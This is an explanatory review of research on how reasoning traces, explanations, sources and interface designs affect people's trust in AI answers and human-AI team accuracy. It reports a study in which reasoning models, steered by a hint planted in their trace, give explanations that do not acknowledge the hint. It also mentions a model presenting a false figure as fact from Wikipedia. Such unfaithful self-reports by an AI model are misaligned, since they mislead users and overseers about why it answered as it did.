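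Training a model to reason changed its style more than its confidence. On graduate-level questions, a Llama model's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after such training, as its traces filled with hesitation and self-correction. Its internal confidence rose slightly by both estimates the researchers used for this comparison. In the reasoning models they tested, instructions to express confidence faithfully made almost no difference to how well expressed confidence matched internal confidence.

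How poorly a model's decisiveness matches its internal confidence depends on how that confidence is estimated. Over whole traces, decisiveness correlated fairly well with confidence based on token probabilities (0.63) and hardly at all with confidence based on rewriting (0.10). Gani and colleagues suggest that a model may have no single internal confidence for its words to express. Comparing decisiveness with accuracy avoids this problem and is most relevant to someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

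### Explanations without content

Some explanations may persuade people simply by being there. Earlier social psychology research found that people comply with a request more readily when it comes with a justification, even an empty one. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea with a prototype that recommended food. One group of participants got no explanation, another got a real one, and a third got a "placebic" one, which looks like a reason but conveys no information. For the warehouse problem, a placebic explanation might read, "The answer is 3,527 because the system has calculated the number of boxes that remain."

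Eiband and colleagues report that placebic (empty) explanations may produce levels of trust similar to those for real ones. Only 30 people took part, about ten in each group, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The system also predates chatbots, whose explanations are rarely so obviously empty.

*My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, tested a different kind of worthless explanation and points in the other direction. Participants judged whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest had been winners or losers, and some received "bogus" explanations, which seem plausible but have little to do with how the AI made its prediction. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, and those given bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI. People have opinions about songs, as they do about morals, and an explanation gives them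 something to disagree with.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) offers more general evidence from people checking factual claims. Those who had no help reported low confidence. Those who had retrieved passages or a model's explanation were confident even when they were wrong, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence was higher with the passages than with the explanation alone, which suggests that any supporting material, not just a model's explanation, can make people feel that they have checked a claim.

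### A visible formula and a missed mistake

A display can also draw attention away from the case itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. The model was a simple formula. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. Another used eight facts about the flat. All participants saw the eight facts and the predicted price, but only some saw the formula.

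The formula overprices a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which hardly any buyer would want. People who could see the formula had the information to spot this error, but in the first experiment they stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not see it. The second experiment divided the prices by ten, in case participants were unfamiliar with New York prices, and gave the same result.

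When the researchers asked everyone to predict the model's output, people who saw the formula with two facts were the most accurate, so they had not misunderstood the model. They also did not rely on it more in general. On ordinary flats, their estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact version. In the first experiment they said they were more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in the second.

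Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls later estimates towards it. Participants had first guessed the model's price, and their guess stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimate. People who could see the formula guessed the model's price accurately, so for the odd flat they were looking at a price that was far too high. The second explanation was overload, in which the extra numbers keep people from noticing the three bathrooms.

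In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula then did no harm. This fits both explanations, since estimating first changed the number on the screen and also made people look at each flat before seeing the model. The fourth experiment removed the guess, but people who saw the formula still corrected the model less, so anchoring on their own guess can't be the whole explanation. Some participants were also told, in a red message, that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. For them, seeing the formula made no significant difference, although a small one may have remained for the stranger of the two odd flats, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet (p = 0.10).

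The message shows that attention was at least part of the problem. But overload may be the wrong explanation, because the fourth experiment used only the shorter formula, which had just two prices to read. Seeing that the bathrooms accounted for the high price might instead have satisfied people's curiosity, so they didn't ask whether that was a good reason. Testing a panel of equally detailed but irrelevant numbers would help to decide between these explanations, since it should do as much harm as the formula if overload is the cause.

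A reasoning trace is far longer than this formula and gives reasons at every step, so it could have either effect. But a result about the prices of flats and a linear formula may not carry over to language models, and R1's long traces did not increase overreliance in the exam experiment.

### Which mechanisms have researchers tested?

The experiment with flats comes closest to testing a psychological mechanism, because the researchers changed what people attended to and the effect largely disappeared. They also tested one form of anchoring and found that the harm did not depend on it. The model's prediction may still act as an anchor, since people in the first two experiments who saw any prediction valued the odd flats more highly than people who had no model. But this could also be ordinary reliance on a model that had usually been about right.

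Other mechanisms have been proposed but not established. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read explanations shallowly and use length as a shortcut, but they did not measure how people read. Another proposal, ease of processing, is that people judge easy-to-read text as more likely to be true. Using length as a shortcut would make long explanations more convincing, whereas the extra effort of reading them would make them less convincing. Ease of processing is consistent with the higher soundness ratings for nested boxes, and perhaps with the preference for solutions that begin with a plan, but both displays also added text.

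People may also feel that they understand something when they don't. The ratings Hase and Bansal collected and the chatbot users' inflated estimates of their scores are good evidence of this illusion of understanding. It is less clear that the illusion makes people accept wrong answers. The chatbot users overestimated their scores even without any reasoning text, perhaps partly because they enjoyed the tool. In the study with the flats, people missed the mistake even though they understood the formula well.

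Feeling knowledgeable about a topic did not help Steyvers's participants spot such errors. For GPT-3.5, discrimination was 0.600 among people who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% and 0.579 among the rest, with no evidence of a real difference. These were self-ratings on a general topic, though. In the exam experiment, knowing the answer to the particular question did seem to help people who saw no explanation.

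People may also read every arrow in a diagram as a cause. A reader could easily take a premise link in ReasonDiag, or an arrow in an attribution graph, as proof that one step made the model write the next, but neither proves this. None of the experiments described here tested whether people make this mistake. A researcher could give some participants a diagram with correct links and others the same diagram with the links shuffled, then ask which later steps would change if the model had written a particular step differently, and how sure they are of their answers. If both groups were equally sure, the arrows would be convincing people whether or not the links were correct.

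### When hesitation makes people reject right answers

Features that lower trust can also mislead. Steyvers and colleagues used a question in which a moving cart hits another and sticks to it, and the reader has to say what the two carts then have in common. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When the researchers told it to explain why it was unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts stuck together. A shorter version of the explanation ended by saying that a different option was correct. A reader who took these doubts seriously would have rejected a right answer.

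Steyvers and colleagues do not report the effect of doubtful wording separately for right and wrong answers. But they assigned the wording without regard to correctness, so right answers must often have been worded doubtfully, which could only make people's confidence in them less accurate.

Reasoning traces contain a lot of such language. Since reasoning training made the Llama model sound more hesitant without making it less confident by the researchers' estimates, a reader who treats every "wait" as a warning will often be wary for no reason. The exam experiment can't show how many right answers readers reject because of this. Readers of R1's traces accepted more right answers overall but rejected nearly half of the right answers whose traces they found unhelpful, and the traces' length and difficulty could explain those rejections just as well as the hesitant language could. To find out,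 researchers would have to remove the expressions of doubt from a set of traces, leave the calculations unchanged, and compare how often people accept the answers with each version.

Removing expressions of doubt from every display would be a mistake for now, because some mark real weaknesses. The student who examined the trace about the New York Yankees found its fault by noticing that a statistic had first appeared with the words "I'm not sure".

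## Do people and models solve problems better when the reasoning can be inspected and edited?

Some of ReasonDiag's users wanted to correct the faulty steps they found, but the tool only let them view the reasoning. Other tools let people edit the reasoning and have the model continue from the edited version. Their builders hope for complementarity, where a person and a model together do better than either alone. This is hard to achieve because someone who can correct the model's wrong answers can also overturn its right ones.

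### The arithmetic of working together

Suppose a model is right on a share a of problems. The person replaces a share c of its wrong answers with right ones, and a share u of its right answers with wrong ones. Together they score

joint accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c

The person and the model together beat the model alone if the share of all answers that the person corrects, (1 − a)c, is larger than the share that the person changes from right to wrong, au. They must also beat the person working alone, which is harder when the person is better than the model.

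Take a model that is right 85% of the time and a person who is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1,000 problems divide like this:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 595 | 255 |
| Model wrong | 105 | 45 |

The person can correct the model in the 105 cases where only the model is wrong, but can also replace a right answer with a wrong one in the 255 where only the person is wrong. Someone who always insists on their own answer lowers the score from 850 to 700. Someone who insists in 60 of the 105 cases and 20 of the 255 raises it to 890, better than the person or the model alone. If the 20 becomes 70, the score is 840, which is worse than the model alone. Because this model is usually right, the person improves the score only if the share of its wrong answers they correct is more than 5.7 times the share of its right answers they replace with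 wrong ones.

People may find that difficult. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants who saw highlighting kept 69.5% of their correct first answers when the classifier disagreed, but also 61.1% of their wrong ones. At those rates, the pair in this example would score about 767. A display that only made people accept more of the model's answers would bring their score back towards 850. To raise it far above 850, the display has to help them work out who is right when they and the model disagree. Perfect judgement in those cases would bring the score to 955.

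The example assumes that the person and the model make different mistakes. If the person could solve only problems that the model also solves, they could not correct any of the model's wrong answers.

### What happened when researchers combined people and models

In many early experiments, the model was far better than the people, which left little room for a person and a model together to beat the model alone. In one on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0% and the two together 74.6%. Explanations in such experiments brought people's scores closer to the model's, but the model alone would still have done best. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) listed eight such results in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and then chose material on which a model and unaided people did about equally well.

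Their participants either judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or answered 20 LSAT questions, with about 100 people in each group. One group worked alone. The others saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the recommendation, and sometimes also those that supported the opposite verdict. For the LSAT questions, it was a short written argument prepared by the researchers.

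People working with the model did better than either did alone on beer reviews, book reviews and LSAT questions. When people saw only the model's recommendation and its confidence, they judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the model and 82% for people working alone. Adding explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. When the tool also highlighted the words behind its recommendation, the score for beer reviews was 88%. Highlighting chosen by a person worked no better than automatic highlighting.

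For the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. But for the book reviews, the same kind of highlighting improved accuracy on the model's mistakes by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most of those mistakes were obvious to people, who then became warier. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which chatbot users seldom do, and this feedback gave them a chance to discover when to distrust the model.

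Across a wider range of experiments, people working with a model usually don't outperform the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with a model did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

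The pairs did worse than their better member by 0.27 standard deviations in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 standard deviations in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant.

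Who was better at the task mattered even more. When people alone beat the model, the pairs outperformed the better member by 0.46, but when the model beat the people, the pairs fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. The model alone was right 73% of the time on both. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and reached 90% with the model. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and reached 69% with the model, which was still below the model's own score. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule advice about it. Whether the model gave an explanation made no significant difference.

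*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated update, covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies, but it found the same pattern. Pairs of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Unlike in the earlier analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because people also score higher if they simply accept more advice from a stronger model. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers manually checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

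Both meta-analyses set a demanding standard, since someone choosing between a person and a model may not know in advance which will do better. Even so, giving a person the final say in a joint reasoning tool doesn't guarantee that the person and model together will do better than either would alone.

### Answers that are cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* offers a reason why explanations seldom help. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person and a model do better together than either would alone, but only to the extent that the person can use it to check the answer. In their main example, a model claims that there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Without the drawing, a person would have to trust the claim or search the maze, but with it they can check whether the path crosses a wall and search the maze only if it does.

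Highlighting in a film review usually doesn't allow such a check. A model may label a review positive and highlight its enthusiastic opening, even though the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words do sound positive, so they may reassure someone who reads no further. By contrast, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to check an answer about where Einstein was born.

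Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, a person and a model working together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. In three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, they did, but the model's recommendations and confidence scores were enough to produce the gain without explanations. In the remaining five, which include the maze task and several kinds of question answering, explanations did help, and all of them made the answer checkable, as the argument predicts. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking, presumably knowing how each study had turned out.

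Some explanations can show that an answer is right but not that it is wrong. For example, a path that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit hardly helps, though Fok and Weld expect that the shortest paths to all three would.

By this argument, a reasoning trace is often an inefficient way to check an answer. The quickest way to check the warehouse answer is to add the shipped boxes back, which doesn't require any of the four steps. A trace is more useful when there is no such shortcut and each step is much easier to judge than the whole problem.

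Even a bad model would be some help to a person who could check its answers perfectly. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images correctly 80% of the time, assisted by a model that is right only 10% of the time. If the person recognises every right answer from the model and works out the rest alone, their joint accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

### A session with Hippo

Many questions that people bring to a chatbot have no answer that can be checked. For example, whether to step in when ageing parents mismanage their money depends partly on how much the family values independence. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hippo, a tool for such decisions. DeepSeek-R1 reasons through the question, and GPT-4o divides its reasoning into topics.

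Suppose a user asks where to travel during spring break. Hippo shows R1's trace as a tree that grows one branch at a time. A branch on beach destinations might lead to Cancún, Miami and the Caribbean, and then to quieter beaches. When the trace turns to the user's budget, which the user hasn't given, Hippo pauses and prompts the user for it. The user types in an amount, and Hippo adds a node that follows up on it.

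The user can also rewrite a node, delete a whole branch, have the model regenerate a node, or add a new one with their own instruction. When the user asks for the response, Hippo replaces the model's original reasoning with the edited text, and the model writes its answer from there. If the user then points at a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights the parts of the tree that match it in meaning. Pang and colleagues warn that a match does not show that those parts caused the sentence.

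Sixteen people tried both Hippo and a plain-text version of the trace, which they could also edit. They asked about the parents' finances in one case and, in the other, about a friend who keeps eating their food and using their things without asking. They then rated each tool from 1 to 7:

| | Editable text | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 |
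| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
| Confidence in their decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 |
| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 |
| Caution when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 |

The gains in control, sense-making and awareness are statistically significant, and the gain in confidence is only just significant (p = 0.049). The differences in insight, satisfaction and caution could be due to chance.

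Pang and colleagues did not measure the quality of the answers, and they say they do not claim that users' feedback made the answers more accurate or more personal. Participants also rated their own awareness of assumptions and were not asked to name any, which would have been an easy test. Their confidence therefore rose without evidence that their decisions had improved. Seven people said they read Hippo's response more cautiously and seven less cautiously, a split that the averages don't show. One of those who became less cautious trusted the response to follow their feedback.

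Hippo's questions may have mattered more than its tree. Participants rarely changed anything unless Hippo prompted them to, and only four people added their own experiences or opinions when using the plain text. One participant knew the text was editable but not where to start. Another answered one of Hippo's questions by saying that the friend tended to gaslight, and was excited that the response included advice on handling that. A chatbot that asked the same questions before answering might have given the same advice without a tree, but the study didn't test this.

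### Removing or replacing a wrong step

When a problem has a right answer, researchers can measure how editing the reasoning affects accuracy. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that draws a model's reasoning trace as a graph. Users can flag a step as wrong, delete it and everything that follows from it, or add their own step for the model to continue from.

In one problem, a farmer with 15 cows and 23 chickens sells 6 cows and buys 8 chickens, and the question is how many legs are now on the farm. The model correctly counted 36 cow legs and 62 chicken legs, for a total of 98, but then added two for the farmer. The user took less than 15 seconds to prune that step, which left 98 as the answer.

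The reported gains are large. People who could read the trace but not edit it got 74.8% of primary-school maths problems right, compared with 91.7% for those who used Vis-CoT. On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, accuracy rose from 79.5% to 94.1%, and on planning tasks from 68.0% to 92.0%. Trust rose from 2.8 to 4.6 on a five-point scale.

These figures are weak evidence about complementarity, because nobody solved the problems alone. The 24 participants were from a university and had backgrounds in computing or related fields, so many could probably have counted the legs without a model. The comparison group could only accept the model's answer or have it start again, so someone who knew that the answer was 98 could not enter it. Vis-CoT's advantage may come largely from letting people enter what they already knew.

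Other reasons for caution are that Pather and colleagues used Llama-2-70B, which is far behind current models, and report no significance tests. Some of their references point to unrelated work. For example, they cite a paper about audio-visual events as the source for a known weakness in how language models learn facts.

The more recent *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. When a user points out a mistake in the chat, the model may agree that it was wrong and then repeat the mistake. The paper's system lets the user edit the trace like a document with tracked changes. It marks the edited passage for emphasis and removes most of what came after it. It also hides the numbers in the unedited text, so that the model is less likely to reproduce its old calculation. Another model can then condense the result into a new prompt.

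Compared with correcting the model through chat, Deep Interaction improved the success rate of corrections by over 25% and used about 40% fewer tokens on science and mathematics tasks. The paper's introduction describes the same 25% as higher accuracy, but a model can follow a correction at one step and still get the final answer wrong. The researchers calibrated a language model against experts' judgements, then used it to judge most of the results.

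The correction score measures what happens after someone makes a good edit. It doesn't measure how often people find the error or how often they change something that was right. In the study by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, people found errors more often with interactive layouts.

### Does an edit change the answer as the user intended?

In the warehouse problem, a user who changes step 4 to "3 − 1 = 2" may not get the expected answer of 2,527. In preliminary tests, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that a model could keep the corrected step and then repeat the wrong steps that had followed it in the original. Their system therefore deletes the later text and rewords the rest.

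Larger experiments have tested how models respond when someone alters their correct reasoning. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, used problems that nine reasoning models with downloadable weights had all solved. They altered each reasoning trace at one of five points, deleted everything after that point and let the same model continue. Some alterations were harmless, such as a paraphrase. Others added noise, such as a passage from Wikipedia, or were deliberately misleading, such as a false mathematical fact. The models usually still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered more often, and early alterations did more damage.

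If a user changed a correct subtraction into a wrong one, a capable model would therefore probably correct the error, although von Recum and colleagues found that recovery from noise or misleading text could more than triple the length of the trace. The same tendency might lead a model to undo a user's valid correction. Their experiment can't show this, because every trace they altered was correct to begin with.

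Paraphrasing removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check", which often come before a model corrects itself, and it lowered accuracy. Tools that tidy up a trace before returning it to the model could have the same effect. Deep Interaction, for instance, filters out phrases it classes as low-value, including "check". Whether this does harm is unknown, and von Recum and colleagues did not study Qwen-VL-Max, the main model in Deep Interaction's tests.

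Other evidence shows that text inserted into a trace can change the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test that places a hint at the start of the trace, as if the model had written it, without changing the question. If the answer changes in line with the hint, the researchers ask the model why. As the title indicates, the models' explanations do not acknowledge the hint's influence.

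The two findings are compatible. Von Recum and colleagues used problems that the models could solve, so the models had a right answer to return to. A question about where to spend a holiday has no such answer, so editing what the reasoning says about the budget may well have a lasting effect.

Users therefore can't find out whether an edit worked by asking the model. A better check is to compare several answers generated from the original trace with several from the edited one, because a model can give different answers to the same input.

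Inspecting and editing reasoning in this way requires access to the trace itself. Hippo could replace R1's reasoning because R1's weights are public. With commercial models that show only a summary, a user can edit the summary and send it back as a new instruction, but this doesn't change the original trace.

### Time, and thinking for oneself

Inspecting a model's reasoning takes time even when the answer is right. Vis-CoT's users averaged 285 seconds per task, compared with 410 for the group that had to start again after each error, but they were slower than that group on problems the model had solved at the first attempt. Users spend a larger share of their time on such problems when the model is more reliable. In the earlier example, inspection raised the score from 850 to 890 out of 1,000. If each problem took one minute to inspect, each additional right answer would take 25 minutes,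 which is worthwhile for a medical dose but not for a quiz.

Hippo's users disagreed about whether the effort was worthwhile. A financial analyst who used it to consider buying a company cared more about reviewing the logic carefully than about speed. A neuroscientist who asked it about memory felt he had his answer halfway through the tree and wanted to skip to the end. One participant in the main study took the repeated questions as a sign that the model was not very good.

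People may also think less for themselves when a model lays out the reasoning. In the chatbot experiment, people who read the full trace were less likely than those who read the summary to say they had formed their own answer first. An editable trace requires more participation, but the model still chooses the topics. If Hippo's tree omits the possibility that the friend is short of money, a user who only responds to its questions may not think of it.

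None of the studies of editing tools measured whether people reason better or worse on their own afterwards. The meta-analyses don't cover this either, since Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates do not include learning or skill retention. They cite Bastani and colleagues' finding, from school mathematics, that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning. Researchers could test this for Hippo by giving its users a new dilemma a week later, without the tool, and counting the considerations they come up with.

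The case for editing is strongest when a good answer depends partly on the user's preferences. Only the user knows their budget, or how much a friendship matters to them. These tasks resemble the bird pictures more than the fake hotel reviews, because the person is better than the model at one part of the task. Editing also divides the work, since the model lists considerations and the person supplies information the model lacks. In the 2026 meta-analysis, pairs that divided a task in some way did better than others, but this is a correlation and may reflect other features of those experiments.

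Even personal dilemmas involve facts as well as preferences. Children can decide how much weight to give their parents' independence, but whether the parents can still pay their bills is a question of fact. A user who deletes the branch about unpaid bills because it is upsetting will get a worse answer that feels more personal. Pang and colleagues warn that people might steer the model with their own biases and become more confident in the result.

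Researchers could still measure quality in such cases. They could ask people to write down their priorities and the relevant facts beforehand. They could then show them two unlabelled answers, one from the original trace and one from the edited trace, and ask which serves those priorities better. Independent readers could check both answers against the facts.

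## Which designs reduce misplaced trust?

A good remedy for misplaced trust has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and its benefit has to be worth the time it takes. Designers usually judge a remedy by whether people accept fewer wrong answers, but that is not enough because a general warning can achieve the same result by making people more doubtful of all answers.

### Links to sources

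A link to a source lets readers compare an answer with something the model did not write. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and participants agreed with it in the end in nine. The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for another explanation or challenging the answer. Participants kept the same answer in 44 of 47 tasks, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. Checking sources seemed more useful. Participants had checked a source in seven of the 11 cases where they gave the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT.

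In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Every participant saw each of these four combinations once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so Theta was right half the time. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

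| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | d' | Acceptance bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, so d' is negative. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible.

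Explanations made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Using a regression, Kim and colleagues found that sources affected right and wrong answers differently (p = 0.002). This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, since the experiment was large and the researchers had registered their analysis in advance.

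The improvement still left people close to chance, mainly because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When people clicked, they accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones. When they had links but did not click, they accepted about 75% of both. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not account for the whole difference. People also took longer when they clicked, 2.11 minutes per question compared with 1.08.

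Links can reassure people who don't open them. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised participants' confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Fake or irrelevant links might raise confidence just as much without giving people a chance to find the error.

### Contradictions that readers can see

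Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them. This could help many people, since about seven in ten accepted an answer that its own explanation undermined. But none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would also reject right answers when the explanation is muddled. Some probably would, judging by the reactions to the false claim about Miami. A detector would also need a low rate of false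 flags, which ReasonDiag's checker did not achieve.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, contradictions in the model's explanations also helped people check factual claims. For example, the model said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. Among people who saw only an explanation and correctly overruled it, the most common reason was noticing a contradiction like this (40.7%). A summary that tidies the model's text could therefore remove one of the few clues available to a reader who knows nothing about the subject.

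### Arguments for and against

The same study tested whether people judge claims better when they see arguments for both sides. Eighty online workers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Half of the claims were true. One group saw an explanation by GPT-3.5 that included its verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims. Another group saw two GPT-3.5 texts, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. These paired texts resemble the two-sided explanation in the exam experiment, except that readers did not see an answer to accept or reject.

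| | Correct when the model's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| For and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

The d' values are calculated from the other two columns. Agreeing with the model's verdict counts as accepting it, even for people who never saw the verdict.

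People who saw arguments both for and against a claim did much better when the model was wrong, and the paper concludes that showing both sides reduces overreliance. But they did much worse when the model was right, and d' hardly changed. By these figures, overall accuracy falls from about 76% with one explanation to 69% with two. Showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time.

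A likely reason is that a model can argue well for a false claim. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for all-time wins, when he ranked fifth. In the text supporting it, the model presented "third" as a fact from Wikipedia. Readers most often chose the more convincing side (41.8% of the reasons they gave). In another 26.9% of cases, both texts supported the same answer because the model had failed to argue for the other side. That failure is a useful clue, but it may become rarer as models get better at arguing for any side they are given.

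People had a higher d' with the passages than with the model's explanations, but with 16 people per group this could be chance. Reading the passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for an explanation. Adding the explanation to the passages seems to have made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Kim and colleagues saw the same effect when they added explanations to links. The two experiments suggest that a tool with good sources should not put its own argument first.

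### Making people commit or wait

A designer can also keep the explanation the same and change when people see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this in a second food experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

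Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others first had to choose their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the suggestion. The researchers call these requirements cognitive forcing functions, and hoped people would use the interruption to think about the meal before deferring to the AI.

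When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of people followed its suggestion if it was shown immediately, compared with 48% if they first had to commit to their own answer, wait, or ask to see the suggestion. Acceptance of right suggestions fell less, from about 72% to 67% (calculated from the published averages). d', which measures how well people distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones, rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so people seem to have become more selective as well as more doubtful. The three designs that delayed the suggestion did not differ significantly.

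However, overall accuracy did not improve. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with the interruptions and 56% without them, because most suggestions were right and people now rejected slightly more of those. Wrong suggestions still did harm. On the meals where the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 27% of the time with an interruption and 8% without one, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

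Participants rated the system as more complex when it interrupted them (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). Those who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user ratings would again be a poor way to choose between designs.

Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that the interruptions were more useful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, but the evidence for this depends on the task. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy such thinking improved from 8% to 29% at finding the ingredient, and the others improved almost as much, from 9% to 26%. The gain appeared to be confined to the first group only on the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, which nearly everyone failed.

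An interruption works only if people can use the time to think about the problem. In 30 seconds, someone can look at a plate of food and form a view about the rice, but they probably can't form a view about an integral they don't know how to solve.

### Making the check cheaper

People may have sensible reasons for not checking. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that they weigh the costs and benefits of engaging with a task against those of relying on the AI. In a simplified version of this idea, checking is worthwhile when

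q × L > c

where q is the person's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer and c is the cost of checking. If the warehouse clerk thinks that the model makes a mistake once in 20 answers, and a wrong order costs £40, a check is worth up to £2 of the clerk's time. Adding 1,785 back to the model's answer costs far less than that. Reading a trace of a hundred steps may cost more.

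Vasconcelos et al. tested the idea in five studies in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. How often people followed the AI when it was wrong depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced this overreliance in some conditions. The last study measured the value of different explanations with a method adapted from psychology, which estimates how much money people will give up to avoid mental effort.

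These results help explain why many explanations fail. If following an explanation is as much work as solving the problem, people gain little by reading it. The results also suggest that overreliance in an online experiment, where a correct judgement may earn 25 cents, might not carry over to a decision about someone's medicine.

An easy check should also help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because its result depends on whether the answer is right. The interactive graphs for word problems may have helped people in this way.

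The formula also implies that people have less reason to check any particular answer as models improve, because q falls. A check that was worth doing when one answer in five was wrong may not be worth doing when only one in a hundred is, even though the remaining errors may be just as harmful. Designers therefore have to keep reducing the effort that checks take, or save them for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

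### Warnings, confidence levels and marked words

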